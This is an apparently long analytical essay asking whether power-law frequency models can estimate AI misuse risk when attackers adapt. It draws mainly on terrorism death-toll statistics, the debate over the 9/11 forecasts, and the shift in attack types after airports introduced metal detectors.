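# Do heavy-tailed frequency models fit AI misuse when attackers adapt?

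## Heavy-tailed models and the ways an adapting attacker can break them

Most terrorist attacks, data thefts and frauds do little harm, but a very few do as much as hundreds of the others combined. Analysts describe such events by severity (the size of one event in deaths, records stolen or money lost) and frequency (the number of events in a given period). The largest events are too rare for analysts to estimate their probability by counting, so they often fit a curve to the sizes of smaller events and extend it to estimate tail risk, the chance and size of rare, very large harms.

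According to *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), insurers, governments and AI companies will need estimates of this kind for AI. One class of harm they will have to cover is AI misuse, meaning harm that a person causes on purpose with the help of an AI system. (Harm done by an AI system acting against its operator's wishes is a separate class.) Like terrorists and fraudsters, attackers who misuse AI change their behaviour in response to a new defence or tool. After such an adaptation, a curve fitted to the old behaviour may give wrong estimates.

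### The power law

A simple insurance model treats frequency and severity separately. Events arrive at random at a constant average rate, which is called a Poisson process. Each event has a severity drawn from one fixed distribution, and the total loss over a period is the sum of these severities. Carpenter and colleagues use this model, the compound Poisson process, as their starting point for AI. The model needs a severity distribution, and the bell curve is a bad choice for attacks.

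*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) illustrates heavy-tailed distributions with the 600 largest cities in the United States. In the 2000 census, their average population was about 166,000. If city sizes followed a bell curve, the largest would have about 782,000 people, roughly the size of Indianapolis, but New York had 8 million. City sizes have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that values many times larger than the typical one are rare but not negligible.

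The best-known heavy-tailed distribution is the power law. Its probability density, which measures how thickly events crowd around each size x, falls as x to the power of minus α. The number α is the tail exponent, and a lower α means a heavier tail. Real data seldom follow a power law all the way down to the smallest events, so analysts fit it only above a threshold, which the papers write as x_min. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, give the exceedance probability, the chance that one event above the threshold is at least of size x, as

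q = (x / x_min)^−(α − 1)

The exponent in this formula is α − 1, not α, which often causes confusion. Some papers report α − 1. Others fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a flexible curve for values above a threshold, and report its shape ξ. When ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with α = 1 + 1/ξ, so ξ = 0.5 corresponds to α = 3.

*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* (Newman, 2005) shows that a power law has no finite mean when α is at or below 2. The mean is the sum, over all sizes, of each size multiplied by its density, and for these values of α that sum grows without limit. The variance, the usual measure of spread, uses the square of the size, so its sum diverges when α is at or below 3.

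Any actual record of events still has an average, because it contains a finite number of finite losses. But when α is at or below 2, that average does not reliably predict the average of the next record of the same length, since one new event can swamp it. The largest event also grows with the number of events n, roughly as n^(1/(α − 1)). When α is 2, a record with ten times as many events has a largest event about ten times as big.

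Insurers must hold more capital against the same expected loss when the tail is heavier, and if it is heavy enough, selling more policies no longer spreads the risk. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, warn that losses from AI agents could become that heavy-tailed if little is done to control the largest ones.

### From a fitted tail to the chance of a disaster

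The estimate takes two steps, and the first is to fit the tail. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman estimate α by dividing each severity by a threshold, averaging the natural logarithms of the results, and adding 1 to the reciprocal of that average. If the average is two thirds, α is 2.5. They try each candidate threshold and keep the one whose fitted curve lies closest to the data. A threshold that is too low includes small events that follow some other pattern, and one that is too high discards usable data.

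The second step turns the fitted tail into a chance of disaster. If one event has probability q of reaching size x, it has probability 1 − q of falling short. All n events fall short with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance that at least one reaches x is

1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose a record holds 100 events above the threshold, and an analyst wants to estimate the chance that another 100 will include one at least 1,000 times the threshold. If the threshold is 10 deaths, that means an attack killing at least 10,000 people.

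| Tail exponent α | Chance that one event is this large | Chance of at least one in 100 events | Mean severity above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | about 10% | not finite |
| 2.5 | 1 in 31,600 | 0.3% | 3 times the threshold |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 2 times the threshold |

Each half-point change in α changes the estimated chance of an event at least 1,000 times the threshold by a factor of about thirty. With 100 events, the standard error of α is around 0.15, which makes short records hard to use. If α is 2.5, only one event in a hundred exceeds about 22 times the threshold, so a record of this length would normally contain nothing close to 1,000 times. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, allow for some of this uncertainty by refitting the tail to thousands of resampled copies of the record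 and averaging the resulting probabilities.

### Rival curves

The log-normal and stretched exponential distributions are alternatives to the power law. Under a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of severity follows a bell curve. Under a stretched exponential, the probability of exceeding severity x falls as e^(−λx^β), and the tail is heavy when β is below 1. Both curves eventually drop faster than any power law, but they can look almost the same as one over the range that a typical record covers.

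Clauset, Shalizi and Newman tested how well an analyst can separate such curves. They drew 100 points each from a power law with α at 2.5, a log-normal, and an exponential, which is not heavy-tailed. All three looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes, the traditional sign of a power law. Their test draws many artificial samples from the fitted power law and rejects the power law if at most one in ten of those samples fits as badly as the data. With 100 points or fewer, the test typically could not reject the power law for any of the three.

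The choice among those three distributions matters only when extrapolating. The chance that 100 events include one at 1,000 times the threshold is 0.3% under the power law, about 0.14% under the log-normal, and less than 10^-800 under the exponential. At a million times the threshold, the chance under the log-normal is hundreds of thousands of times smaller than under the power law.

Of 24 real data sets that researchers had described as power laws, 17 passed the same test. After the authors compared the power law with rival curves, it was truly convincing for only one data set, the frequency of words in English text. Deaths in terrorist attacks were among the data sets that a power law, a log-normal and a stretched exponential could all plausibly describe. The authors advise looking for a reason outside the statistics, such as a known mechanism, to prefer one curve. Nobody yet has such a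 mechanism for AI misuse, so it is more honest to report the answer under each plausible curve.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula 1 − (1 − q)^n rests on four assumptions: events are independent, so one attack does not affect the likelihood or severity of the next; their severities all come from the same distribution; the process that produces them is stationary, meaning it does not change over time; and the record includes every event above the threshold.

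Clauset, Young and Gleditsch call the first two assumptions an idealisation and note that many terrorist events are clearly correlated. Changing the model can fix some violations. Ross and Markwick (2026), in *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process*, observe that large stock-market losses come in bursts and are bigger in some periods than in others. In their model, each extreme event raises the rate of further ones by an amount that fades over time, and severity can differ from one burst to the next. On four real data sets, it predicted held-out events better than the simpler variants they tried.

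But a model like theirs estimates the timing of events from past data, so it can handle a process that keeps clustering in much the same way. An unprecedented defence or tool creates a structural break, a point in time after which the fitted model no longer describes new events, and the earlier data contain no sign of it.

### Earthquakes and attackers

A more basic objection than bursts to using these models for attacks is that attackers may react to the risk estimates. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) contrasts terrorists with earthquakes, which happen regardless of anyone's estimates. In its example, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker knows the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they are too hard, and carries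 out the middle one. The ranking is then wrong because the attacker used it. If the attacker instead picks whichever attack the experts rank as most likely to succeed, any ranking comes true, even a random one.

*Danger Zone*, a review of terrorism risk methods from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, disputes this argument. The argument holds only if attackers know how defenders assigned their probabilities, and taken to its conclusion, it implies that nobody should calculate probabilities at all. Analysts would then rely on qualitative judgement, which the review considers to be in effect a probability estimate.

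That reply works against the ranking examples, but less well against another of Brown and Cox's examples, in which the attacker does some research without ever seeing the defender's estimates. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, so the defender expects B and could put the whole budget there. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, 40% of the time he will learn that it won't and switch to A. The expected number of lives saved is then 540,000 if the defender protects only against B and 576,000 if the defender splits the budget. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) reaches a similar, more general result. The best policy against chance concentrates resources where they have the most effect, while the best policy against an adversary spreads them to protect the most vulnerable sites.

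None of this rules out a frequency model, because such a model does not predict which target an attacker will choose. In *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment*, written for insurers soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Woo considers it achievable to estimate losses over a period of months, but not to predict the next attack. Clauset and Woodard suggest that local contingencies may average out worldwide, much as birth rates stay regular although each conception is unpredictable. This averaging works only while local changes are roughly independent, which they are not when a new defence goes up everywhere at once or a new tool reaches every attacker in the same month.

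### Five things an attacker can change

Adaptation can change the rate of attacks. In Woo's simplest model, very large attacks succeed only while security is relaxed, and each success brings a period of strict security that then wears off. If successes come at rate U during relaxed periods and strict security erodes at rate V, the long-run rate is UV/(U + V). With U and V both at one a year, there is an attack every two years on average. If governments keep security strict for four times as long, there is one every five years. New tools can raise the rate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) measures this effect of AI as "volume uplift", which compares the number of attempts multiplied by the number of actors with and without AI, and generally finds an increase in its models.

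When the chance of a disaster is small, it rises in proportion to the number of events. In the worked example with α at 2.5, ten times as many attacks raise it from 0.3% to about 3%. The risk therefore depends on the total number of attacks, not the rate per use. Trout and colleagues report that an index of AI incidents, covering misuse and other harmful output together, roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew about 350% a year. Over that period, incidents per use fell by about 80%, but the number of incidents roughly quadrupled. They consider the data too noisy, and the period too short, for strong conclusions.

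Attackers can also change their mix of methods. Moving from a defended method or target to a less defended one is called displacement, which Woo compares to water following the path of least resistance. Suppose 90 of 100 attacks use a method with α at 3 and 10 use a method with α at 2. The chance that at least one attack reaches 1,000 times the threshold is about 1%. If a new defence shifts attackers towards the second method until the split is even, that chance rises to about 5%, although the number of attacks and both values of α are unchanged.

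The exponent α can change as attackers adapt. Woo argues that before September 2001 al-Qaeda preferred targets where losses would be greater, which skewed severity towards heavy losses, and that pressure from security services afterwards made the largest operations harder to carry out. AI may instead make the largest attacks easier. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* defines "target uplift" as the extent to which AI lets attackers who used to hit small victims go after richer and better-defended ones. If only the best-equipped attackers gain this ability, the tail gets heavier. If every attack does twice the damage, α doesn't change, but with α at 2.5 the chance of an attack reaching any given large size becomes 2.8 times as high.

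Attackers can also raise the largest possible harm. A pure power law has no upper limit, but a thief cannot take more than the account holds. Suppose the practical ceiling is 500 times the threshold. The chance of an event at 1,000 times is then zero, whatever the fitted curve implies. If a new tool raises the ceiling to 5,000 times, the chance of such an event among 100 rises to about 0.3%, while the many small events look the same as before. Carpenter and colleagues call inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled in April 2026, is some reason to worry about this. Trout and colleagues describe it as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, and Anthropic at first restricted access so that defenders could patch their systems.

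Finally, adaptation can change what gets recorded. Attackers may turn to methods that victims fail to notice or are ashamed to report. If an event's chance of going unrecorded doesn't depend on its size, the estimate of α is unaffected and only the estimated rate is too low. If small events go missing more often than large ones, the fitted tail is too heavy. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch limited their terrorism data to events that injured or killed someone because reporting bias affects those least. Even a complete list of attacks omits plots that the police stopped. Clauset and Woodard therefore treat their results as probabilities given past prevention efforts, and a government that cuts those efforts can no longer rely on those probabilities.

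### Three tests

A frequency model of attacks should be tested on whether it fits past data, predicted later data, and still held after defences or tools changed.

A model fits past data if it passes the goodness-of-fit test and neither the log-normal nor the stretched exponential fits clearly better. This is the easiest requirement to meet, especially with few events, and most published models are tested no further.

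Analysts test a model's predictions by fixing the model at one date and scoring it on later events. Whether a rare disaster occurs is a poor basis for the score. If one model gives a 30% chance of an enormous attack in the next decade, another gives 5%, and no such attack happens, the outcome favours the second model by odds of only about 1.4 to 1. The number of events and the sizes of the moderate ones are far more informative, because there are many such events.

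A model can predict well for years because nothing changed. Answering the third question therefore requires a change with a known date, such as a new kind of airport screening, a new payment card or a new AI model, and data from before and after it. If the model fails, it matters which of the five changes was responsible, because analysts can detect a shift in the rate from small events within months and refit the model, but a higher ceiling on attack size may not show up in the data until after a very large attack.

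## Deaths in terrorist attacks: a power law and a ten-year forecast

Terrorism has a long record, a countable harm, and a published forecast whose period has ended. In 2007 Clauset and colleagues fitted a power law to death tolls in a database kept by the National Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism (MIPT). In 2013 Clauset and Woodard extended the record, estimated how likely an attack as deadly as September 11, 2001 had been, and forecast the chance of another between 2012 and 2021.

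### How likely was 9/11?

By June 2006 the database held 28,445 attacks since 1968, of which 9,101 had killed someone. Clauset and colleagues found that a power law with an exponent α of 2.38 described the 547 attacks that killed at least 12 people. Earlier statistical work had mostly tried to predict how many attacks a country would suffer from its form of government, income and past attacks. When Clauset's team refitted one such model to deaths, it predicted fewer than 10 deaths for every attack, including the attack on New York, which killed 2,749.

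The 2013 paper covers 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, of which 994 killed ten or more people. For those 994 attacks, the power-law exponent α is 2.4 ± 0.1. The power law passes the goodness-of-fit test (p = 0.40), but the log-normal and the stretched exponential also remain plausible.

The New York death toll is about 275 times the threshold. Under the power law, an attack above the threshold has a 1 in 2,600 chance (275^−1.4) of being at least that deadly. Among 994 such attacks, the chance of at least one is 32%.

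That sum treats α and the threshold as known, which Clauset and Woodard's resampling method avoids. They removed 9/11 from the record, so that it could not raise its own estimated probability, and then repeated three steps 10,000 times:

1. Draw a new record of the same length at random from the old one, allowing repeats.
2. Fit a threshold and an α to the new record.
3. Calculate the chance that at least one attack above the threshold reaches 2,749 deaths.

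Across the 10,000 resampled records, with the threshold held at 10 deaths, the average chance of at least one such attack in the forty years was 30%, with a 90% range of 20% to 41%. When the threshold was refitted each time, the average rose to 35% and the range widened to 18–67%. The range widened because 15% of the resampled records produced a threshold of 4 or 5 deaths and a heavier tail, with α near 2.2. The stretched exponential gave 19% and the log-normal 11%. The published range is therefore 11–35%, and the paper's conclusion is that the size of 9/11 was not a statistical outlier.

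The estimate depends heavily on where the curve starts. A 2009 report for the US Department of Defense used one power law for all deadly attacks, from one death upwards, and put the chance at 23%. Clauset and Woodard repeated the calculation with corrected inputs and got 18%. They also showed that this is too low, because such a curve predicts that 4.0% of deadly attacks kill ten or more people, while the real share is 7.5%.

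The estimates also depend on the database. The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database, which defines terrorism more broadly, holds 38,255 deadly attacks from 1970 to 2007. With these data, α is 2.91 above 39 deaths, and the chance of a 9/11-sized attack is 53%, with a range of 12–85%. However, the power law fails the goodness-of-fit test on these data. The paper's suggested explanation is that so many of the recorded tolls are round numbers such as 20, 100 or 200.

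### Where the tail begins

The *Annals of Applied Statistics* published the 2013 paper with six comments, each titled *Discussion of "Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events"*. The sharpest disagreement in them is about the threshold.

Reich and Porter (2013) fitted the more flexible generalised Pareto distribution and raised the threshold in steps.

| Threshold (deaths) | Attacks above it | Tail exponent α | Chance of a 9/11-sized attack |
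|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 853 | about 2.8 | 9% |
| 50 | 102 | about 3.9 | 1% |
| 100 | 33 | none (the curve has an upper limit) | about 0 |

They ask whether the 853 attacks are comparable to 9/11. They compare the problem to rainfall in the southern United States, where most of the data come from ordinary thunderstorms but most of the extremes come from tropical storms, so data on thunderstorms may be a poor guide to tropical storms.

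Mohler (2013) looked only at bombings, the weapon type with the highest estimated chance of a 9/11-sized attack (37%). The 40 to 50 deadliest bombings deviated from the fitted line. A power law that bends at 80 deaths, with 43 bombings above the bend, lowered that chance to about 4%. A likelihood test favored the bent curve, but not conclusively (p = 0.07), and Mohler concedes that 43 events may be too few. He also notes that with α at 2.4, a record of 994 attacks has a 1% chance of containing one that kills about 37,000 people or more. He asks whether a knife or a gun could kill that many people, and if not, whether one curve should cover every weapon.

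In a third comment, Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on artificial data, where the true probability is known. They drew 1,000 records from each of three curves and ran the original code on them, with and without the threshold supplied. A 90% range should contain the true probability 90% of the time. It roughly did in four of the six set-ups, but in the other two it did so only 64% and 71% of the time. In the 71% case, the data came from a generalised Pareto curve, and the code tended to choose too low a threshold and so too heavy a tail. The published ranges may therefore be too narrow.

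Clauset and Woodard answer in their *Rejoinder of "Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events"* (2013) that a flexible curve fitted to the few attacks above a high threshold can end up fitting noise. Statisticians also have no agreed way to compare models fitted to samples of different sizes. This is a good reply to the estimate of zero, which rests on 33 attacks. It is less convincing against the estimate of 1%, with a range up to 7%, which uses a threshold of 50 and rests on 102 attacks. Depending on the threshold and the curve, the same forty years of data give estimates from about zero to 35%, and there are too few attacks above 100 deaths to tell which is right.

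### Does the pattern hold over time?

The best evidence for a stable pattern comes from 1999 to 2006. The yearly number of deadly attacks worldwide rose about twentyfold, from 180 to 3,555, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the share killing ten or more people stayed near 8%. Excluding those two countries, the yearly count never exceeded 857, and the share was about 7%.

This is limited evidence because the share of attacks above ten deaths determines only how many events are in the tail. Two tails with the same share can have very different values of α, the exponent that determines the chance of a disaster. Clauset and colleagues tested the shape directly by fitting a power law to successive two-year windows. The fit was very close in 41% of windows and middling in 49%. *Common Statistical Patterns in Urban Terrorism* (2019) reports that deaths per attack from 2002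 to 2014 still follow a power law within individual cities, and gives exponents for two of them. The persistence of the power law is only partly reassuring, because an insurer or a government needs to know the exponent.

The exponent α varies by region and weapon. Counting deaths and injuries together, Clauset and colleagues found an α of 2.0 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD and 2.5 elsewhere. Attacks were rarer in OECD countries, but their severity had a heavier tail. In an earlier paper, *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, Clauset and Young found 1.7 for the G7 countries and 2.5 for the rest. By weapon, α was 2.6 for knives, 2.5 for explosives, 2.4 for firearms and 1.9 for fire. It was about 1.5 for chemical and biological weapons, but that estimate is based on only 19 attacks.

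The worldwide α of 2.4 therefore describes a mixture, and it will change if the mixture changes, for instance when attackers switch from a guarded method to another. Clauset and Woodard fitted each weapon type separately and combined the results, which raised the estimated chance of a 9/11-sized attack from 35% to 56%. Mohler points out that the database files 9/11 itself under "other" weapons, a category with only a 6% estimated chance of an attack that size. If that category behaves differently from the rest, 9/11 looks like an outlier again.

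Some of the change in α came from a change in how attacks were recorded. Until 1998 the RAND Corporation ran the database and recorded mainly international attacks, in which attacker and target come from different countries. MIPT then took over, and the database began to include many more domestic attacks. In the two-year windows, α rose from about 2 to about 2.5. Clauset and colleagues attribute this to the change in recording, which is plausible because α for the international attacks alone is about 1.9. An analyst who did not know about the handover might have credited better security. Among attacks above the threshold, a rise in α from 2 to 2.5 makes an attack at least 275 times the threshold about 17 times less likely. The size of the rise also depends on the threshold. Clauset and Young, using data to 2004 and thresholds of one and two deaths, found that α rose only from 1.92 to 2.00.

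Gill (2013) doubts that forty years of terrorism can be treated as one process. Domestic terrorism in Western Europe declined sharply after groups such as the Provisional IRA and Baader-Meinhof faded, while Chechen attacks appeared after the Soviet collapse. The method tends to select one of two thresholds, one near 4 or 5 deaths and the other near 10. Gill sees this as a hint that the data span two or more eras, while Clauset and Woodard think it may come from pooling different kinds of local attack.

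Another comment, by White (2013), shows how a forecast can go wrong when the era changes. Nobody had assassinated an American president before 1865, but assassins killed three between 1865 and 1901. An analyst in 1864 would have forecast none for the next forty years. One in 1902, extrapolating from the previous forty, would have forecast five for the twentieth century, but there was only one.

### Scoring the forecast for 2012–2021

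Clauset and Woodard used three scenarios instead of predicting the number of attacks: an "optimistic" 400 deadly attacks a year, roughly the level of 1998–2002; a "status quo" of 2,000, the 2007 level; and a "pessimistic" 10,000. In each, they assumed that 8.3% of deadly attacks would kill ten or more people and that the sizes of those attacks would follow the old curve. The table gives their estimates of the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths. The column for 5,000 a year is interpolated between their figures.

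| Tail model | 400 a year | 2,000 a year | 5,000 a year | 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 12% | 46% | about 77% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 7% | 31% | about 59% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 4% | 19% | about 41% | 64% |

The number of attacks matters more here than the choice of curve, as Mohler observed.

Terrorism peaked during the forecast decade, with nearly 17,000 attacks and more than 44,000 deaths in 2014, according to *Global Terrorism Overview* (2020) by START, the University of Maryland consortium that runs the Global Terrorism Database. It then declined for five years, to 8,473 attacks and 20,309 deaths in 2019. The attack counts include attacks that killed nobody. In 2013, half of all attacks had no fatalities, about 40% killed one to five people, and 10% killed six or more (Goepner 2014).

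If half of attacks were deadly in other years too, there were roughly 8,500 deadly attacks in 2014 and 4,200 in 2019. The US State Department counted 6,771 attacks in 2012 and 9,707 in 2013, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Reports on International Terrorism*. These figures imply at least 40,000 deadly attacks from 2012 to 2019, or about 5,000 a year. That rate is between the status quo and pessimistic scenarios, and the 2014 figure is close to the pessimistic one.

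The comparison is rough because the forecast used MIPT's records and these counts do not. Up to 2007, the Global Terrorism Database held nearly three times as many deadly attacks as MIPT's records. Part of that gap comes from domestic attacks missing from MIPT's records before 1998, so dividing the recent counts by three would overcorrect, but on MIPT's narrower definition the decade might look more like the status quo. Alternatively, Clauset and Woodard's own result on the Global Terrorism Database, 53% for 38,255 deadly attacks, scales to roughly 60% for 50,000.

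The yearly counts also have breaks. The State Department's total fell by a third, from 10,283 in 2011 to 6,771 in 2012. The National Counterterrorism Center had compiled the figures from 2004 to 2011, so the drop coincides with a change in who collected the data.

No attack in the decade killed as many as 2,749 people. According to State Department figures reported by CTV News, 20 attacks killed more than 100 people each in 2014, up from two in 2013. The deadliest in those figures was the Islamic State's killing of 670 prisoners at a Mosul prison in June 2014. The death toll of another massacre that month, of captured cadets from Camp Speicher near Tikrit, is disputed, with the highest estimates around 1,700. The deadliest attacks of 2019, the Easter bombings in Sri Lanka, killed more than 250.

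A decade without a 9/11-sized attack does little to settle whether the power law or the log-normal is right. At 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the chance of such a decade was 54% under the power law and 81% under the log-normal, which favours the log-normal by odds of 1.5 to 1. At 5,000 a year the odds are about 2.6 to 1. At 2,000 a year, it would take more than seventy years without a 9/11-sized attack for the odds to reach 20 to 1. Only the combination of a power law and 10,000 attacks a year looks doubtful, because it left a 6% chance of a decade without one.

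The record provides a sharper test of Mohler's forecast, which was for the number of attacks killing ten or more. He fitted a model to the Global Terrorism Database from 1980 to 2011 in which the attack rate fluctuates but tends to return to its long-run average. The model put most of the probability on a total between 1,000 and 3,000 for 2012–2021, which made the status quo, with about 1,650, the most likely of the three scenarios. Applying the 8.3% share to 40,000 deadly attacks gives about 3,300 attacks killing ten or more by the end of 2019, two years before the forecast period ended. If that estimate is close, the total exceeded his range. The main cause was the Islamic State's campaign in Iraq and Syria, which began in earnest after his data ended.

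### October 7, 2023

Two years after the forecast period ended, Hamas attacked Israel and killed about 1,200 people. *Hamas's October 7 Attack*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, ranks it as the third-deadliest terrorist attack since 1970. The ranking excludes attacks on military targets, campaigns to take territory, ethnic cleansing and guerrilla fighting in active conflicts. Vision of Humanity, a website that tracks terrorism, counts the Hamas attack as the deadliest single attack since 9/11.

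The attack would not have fulfilled the forecast even if it had come earlier, since it was less than half the required size. But attacks of this size allow a better test, because the power law predicts more of them. With α at 2.4, attacks with at least 1,200 deaths should be about 3.2 times as frequent as attacks with at least 2,749. That implies two or three attacks with at least 1,200 deaths between 2012 and 2023 if there are 2,000 deadly attacks a year, and about six if there are 5,000.

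The record contains one or two such attacks, depending on the true toll at Camp Speicher. That fits the lower rate well. At the higher rate, the chance of seeing two or fewer is about 7%, which suggests that the tail may be lighter than the fitted power law, or that the power law should be used with MIPT's narrower count of attacks. The test is slightly biased toward the heavy tail because the cut-off of 1,200 deaths was chosen after an attack of that size had happened.

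The answer also depends on what counts as one attack. In MIPT's database an entry is one target in one city on one day, so 9/11 appears as three events, and the 2,749 deaths are only those in New York. On October 7 more than 1,000 fighters crossed the border at nearly 30 points, so the same rule would split that day into many smaller entries. Schoenberg (2013) warned in his comment that deciding where one event ends and the next begins can be extremely difficult and subjective, for both terrorism and earthquakes.

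### Why severity might follow a power law

Clauset and Woodard preferred the power law both because of the risk of overfitting and because it was the only one of the curves with a published mechanism explaining how terrorism could produce it. That mechanism, from the 2007 paper, is a competition between planning and detection.

Suppose that an attack's severity grows exponentially with planning time t, as x_min·e^(κt), where κ is the growth rate. Suppose also that plots fail at a constant rate λ, because police discover them or the plotters give up, so a fraction e^(−λt) survive to time t. If plotters are equally likely to aim for any planning time, the share of completed attacks that took longer than t to plan is also e^(−λt).

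An attack needs a planning time of ln(x/x_min)/κ to reach size x. Putting that time into the survival formula gives

P(severity ≥ x) = e^(−λ·ln(x/x_min)/κ) = (x/x_min)^(−λ/κ)

This is the power law's exceedance probability, with λ/κ in place of α − 1. So

α = 1 + λ/κ

(Clauset and colleagues swap the two letters.) An α of 2.4 means that the risk of discovery builds up 1.4 times as fast as severity grows. Clauset and colleagues illustrate the idea with two terrorist plots. Planning for 9/11 is believed to have begun in 1996. The attempt on the London Underground on July 21, 2005 appears to have been a hurried copy of the bombings two weeks earlier, and none of its four main charges went off.

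Because λ/κ is an exponent, modest changes in either rate have large effects on the extremes.

| Change | α | Chance that an attack above the threshold is at least 275 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Severity grows twice as fast (κ doubles) | 1.7 | 1 in 51 |
| Risk of discovery doubles (λ doubles) | 3.8 | 1 in 6.8 million |
| Both double | 2.4 | 1 in 2,600 |

Doubling κ makes a 9/11-sized attack about 50 times more likely, which would raise the expected number among the 994 attacks above the threshold from 0.4 to about 20. In practice, the weapon, the target or the available resources would limit an attack's size, and the paper allows for such a limit.

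The last row of the table gives a suggested explanation for why α stayed roughly stable for forty years. States and terrorists may adapt to each other as hosts and parasites do, and keep their capabilities about level. If so, both sides could change constantly while α barely moved. A steady α would then not show that attackers had stopped adapting, nor would it rule out a change in α if a new tool helped one side before the other. An AI system that made planning more productive would raise κ, and one that helped investigators find plots would raise λ.

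The competition model was presented as a toy model with unrealistic idealisations, and Clauset and Young acknowledged that its two rates would be difficult to measure. Johnson and colleagues had proposed a rival model in which insurgent groups merge and break apart over time. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset, 2009) generalised that idea. The original merging model gives α = 2.5, so an observed value near 2.4 is consistent with either model. Faster planning is enough to change α in the competition model, whereas in the merging model α depends on how groups form and split. Clauset and colleagues doubted that 2.5 could be universal, given how much α varied between weapons and countries. They also ruled out the simpler explanation that death tolls reflect the sizes of the cities attacked, because the correlation between the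 two was only about 0.2.

Both papers warn against taking the pattern as a law of nature. Clauset and Woodard's estimates take past prevention as given. They write that large attacks could become rarer faster than small ones, which would mean they had overestimated the risk. Clauset and colleagues expect attackers to find substitutes when governments restrict a weapon or harden a target. They caution against the analogy with natural disasters, because policies aimed at the causes of terrorism might "break the statistical robustness of the patterns we have observed to date". Schoenberg, like Brown and Cox, writes that people may react to the forecast itself.

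The database also could not easily show whether terrorists or the police had gained an advantage, because it omits failed plots. Gill notes that governments sometimes have reason not to report them. An analyst would need those plots to estimate λ separately. With completed attacks alone, a fall in α could mean that terrorists had become better at planning or that the police had become worse at catching them.

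## Aircraft hijackings after metal detectors: attackers switch methods

The worldwide distribution of deaths in terrorist attacks stayed fairly stable for decades, but it combines many methods of attack, and attackers can switch between them. One such switch began on January 5, 1973, when airports in the United States started screening passengers with metal detectors. Airports elsewhere soon did the same. Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, reports that hijackings worldwide had been running at more than 16 a quarter, then dropped almost immediately by nearly 11 a quarter and stayed down.

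A 1978 study by the economist William Landes correctly found far fewer US hijackings in the three years after metal detectors arrived. Hijackings fell by two thirds, but the drop doesn't show what the would-be hijackers did instead.

### The attacks that replaced hijackings

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, modelled several types of attack together, using quarterly counts of transnational attacks (those involving more than one country) from 1968 to 1988. The counts come from ITERATE, a database compiled from newspapers and broadcasts around the world.

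Their method, vector autoregression, uses a set of linked equations, one for each type of attack. With only two types and one quarter of memory, the equation for hijackings would be

h_t = c + a·h_(t−1) + b·k_(t−1) + γ·D_t + error

Here h is the number of hijackings in quarter t, k is the number of other hostage incidents, and D is 0 before the detectors and 1 afterwards. The coefficient γ is the immediate effect of the detectors on hijackings. The coefficient a measures how far one quarter's hijackings carry over into the next, so if b is zero, the effect grows over time to γ/(1 − a). The equation for other hostage incidents has its own detector coefficient, and a positive value indicates displacement.

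Sandler estimates that after the detectors were introduced there were 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, almost 12 more hostage incidents that did not involve aircraft, and 7 more assassinations. That is a net increase of about five attacks a quarter, although threats also fell. Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990), in *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, had already linked the detectors to a rise in other hostage-taking. Bocchino, in *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, a University of Alabama article about Enders's research, describes the result as a one-for-one swap that left the total number of incidents unchanged.

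By the 1993 estimates, 19 new attacks replaced 14 hijackings, so metal detectors reduced total harm only if the average replacement did less than about three quarters as much harm as a hijacking. Sandler thinks the replacements were worse for society. Measuring the difference would require comparing the harm of an assassination with that of a hijacking in which 150 hostages may be released unhurt.

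A similar shift followed when the United States fortified its embassies and missions in October 1976. Attacks on US diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but assassinations of diplomats and military staff outside the walls increased. According to a US National Science Foundation article, Sandler concluded that this may have meant fewer incidents but greater harm to people.

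Some attack types rose and fell together instead of replacing one another. Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors also had the unintended effect of reducing incidents involving diplomats.

Attackers can also keep the method and change the weapon. Sandler notes that hijackers replaced metal guns with plastic ones, and grenades with bottles of flammable liquid, because metal detectors missed the new weapons. Other groups then learned each new trick from news reports.

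Attackers can also change the timing of their attacks. Attacks on American and British targets rose just after the United States bombed Libya in 1986, then returned to their old level within months. Sandler attributes the surge to terrorists bringing forward attacks they had planned for later, and notes that the lull afterwards could look like a success for the raid. A frequency model would overestimate the long-run rate if fitted to the surge and underestimate it if fitted to the lull.

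### How firm is the evidence?

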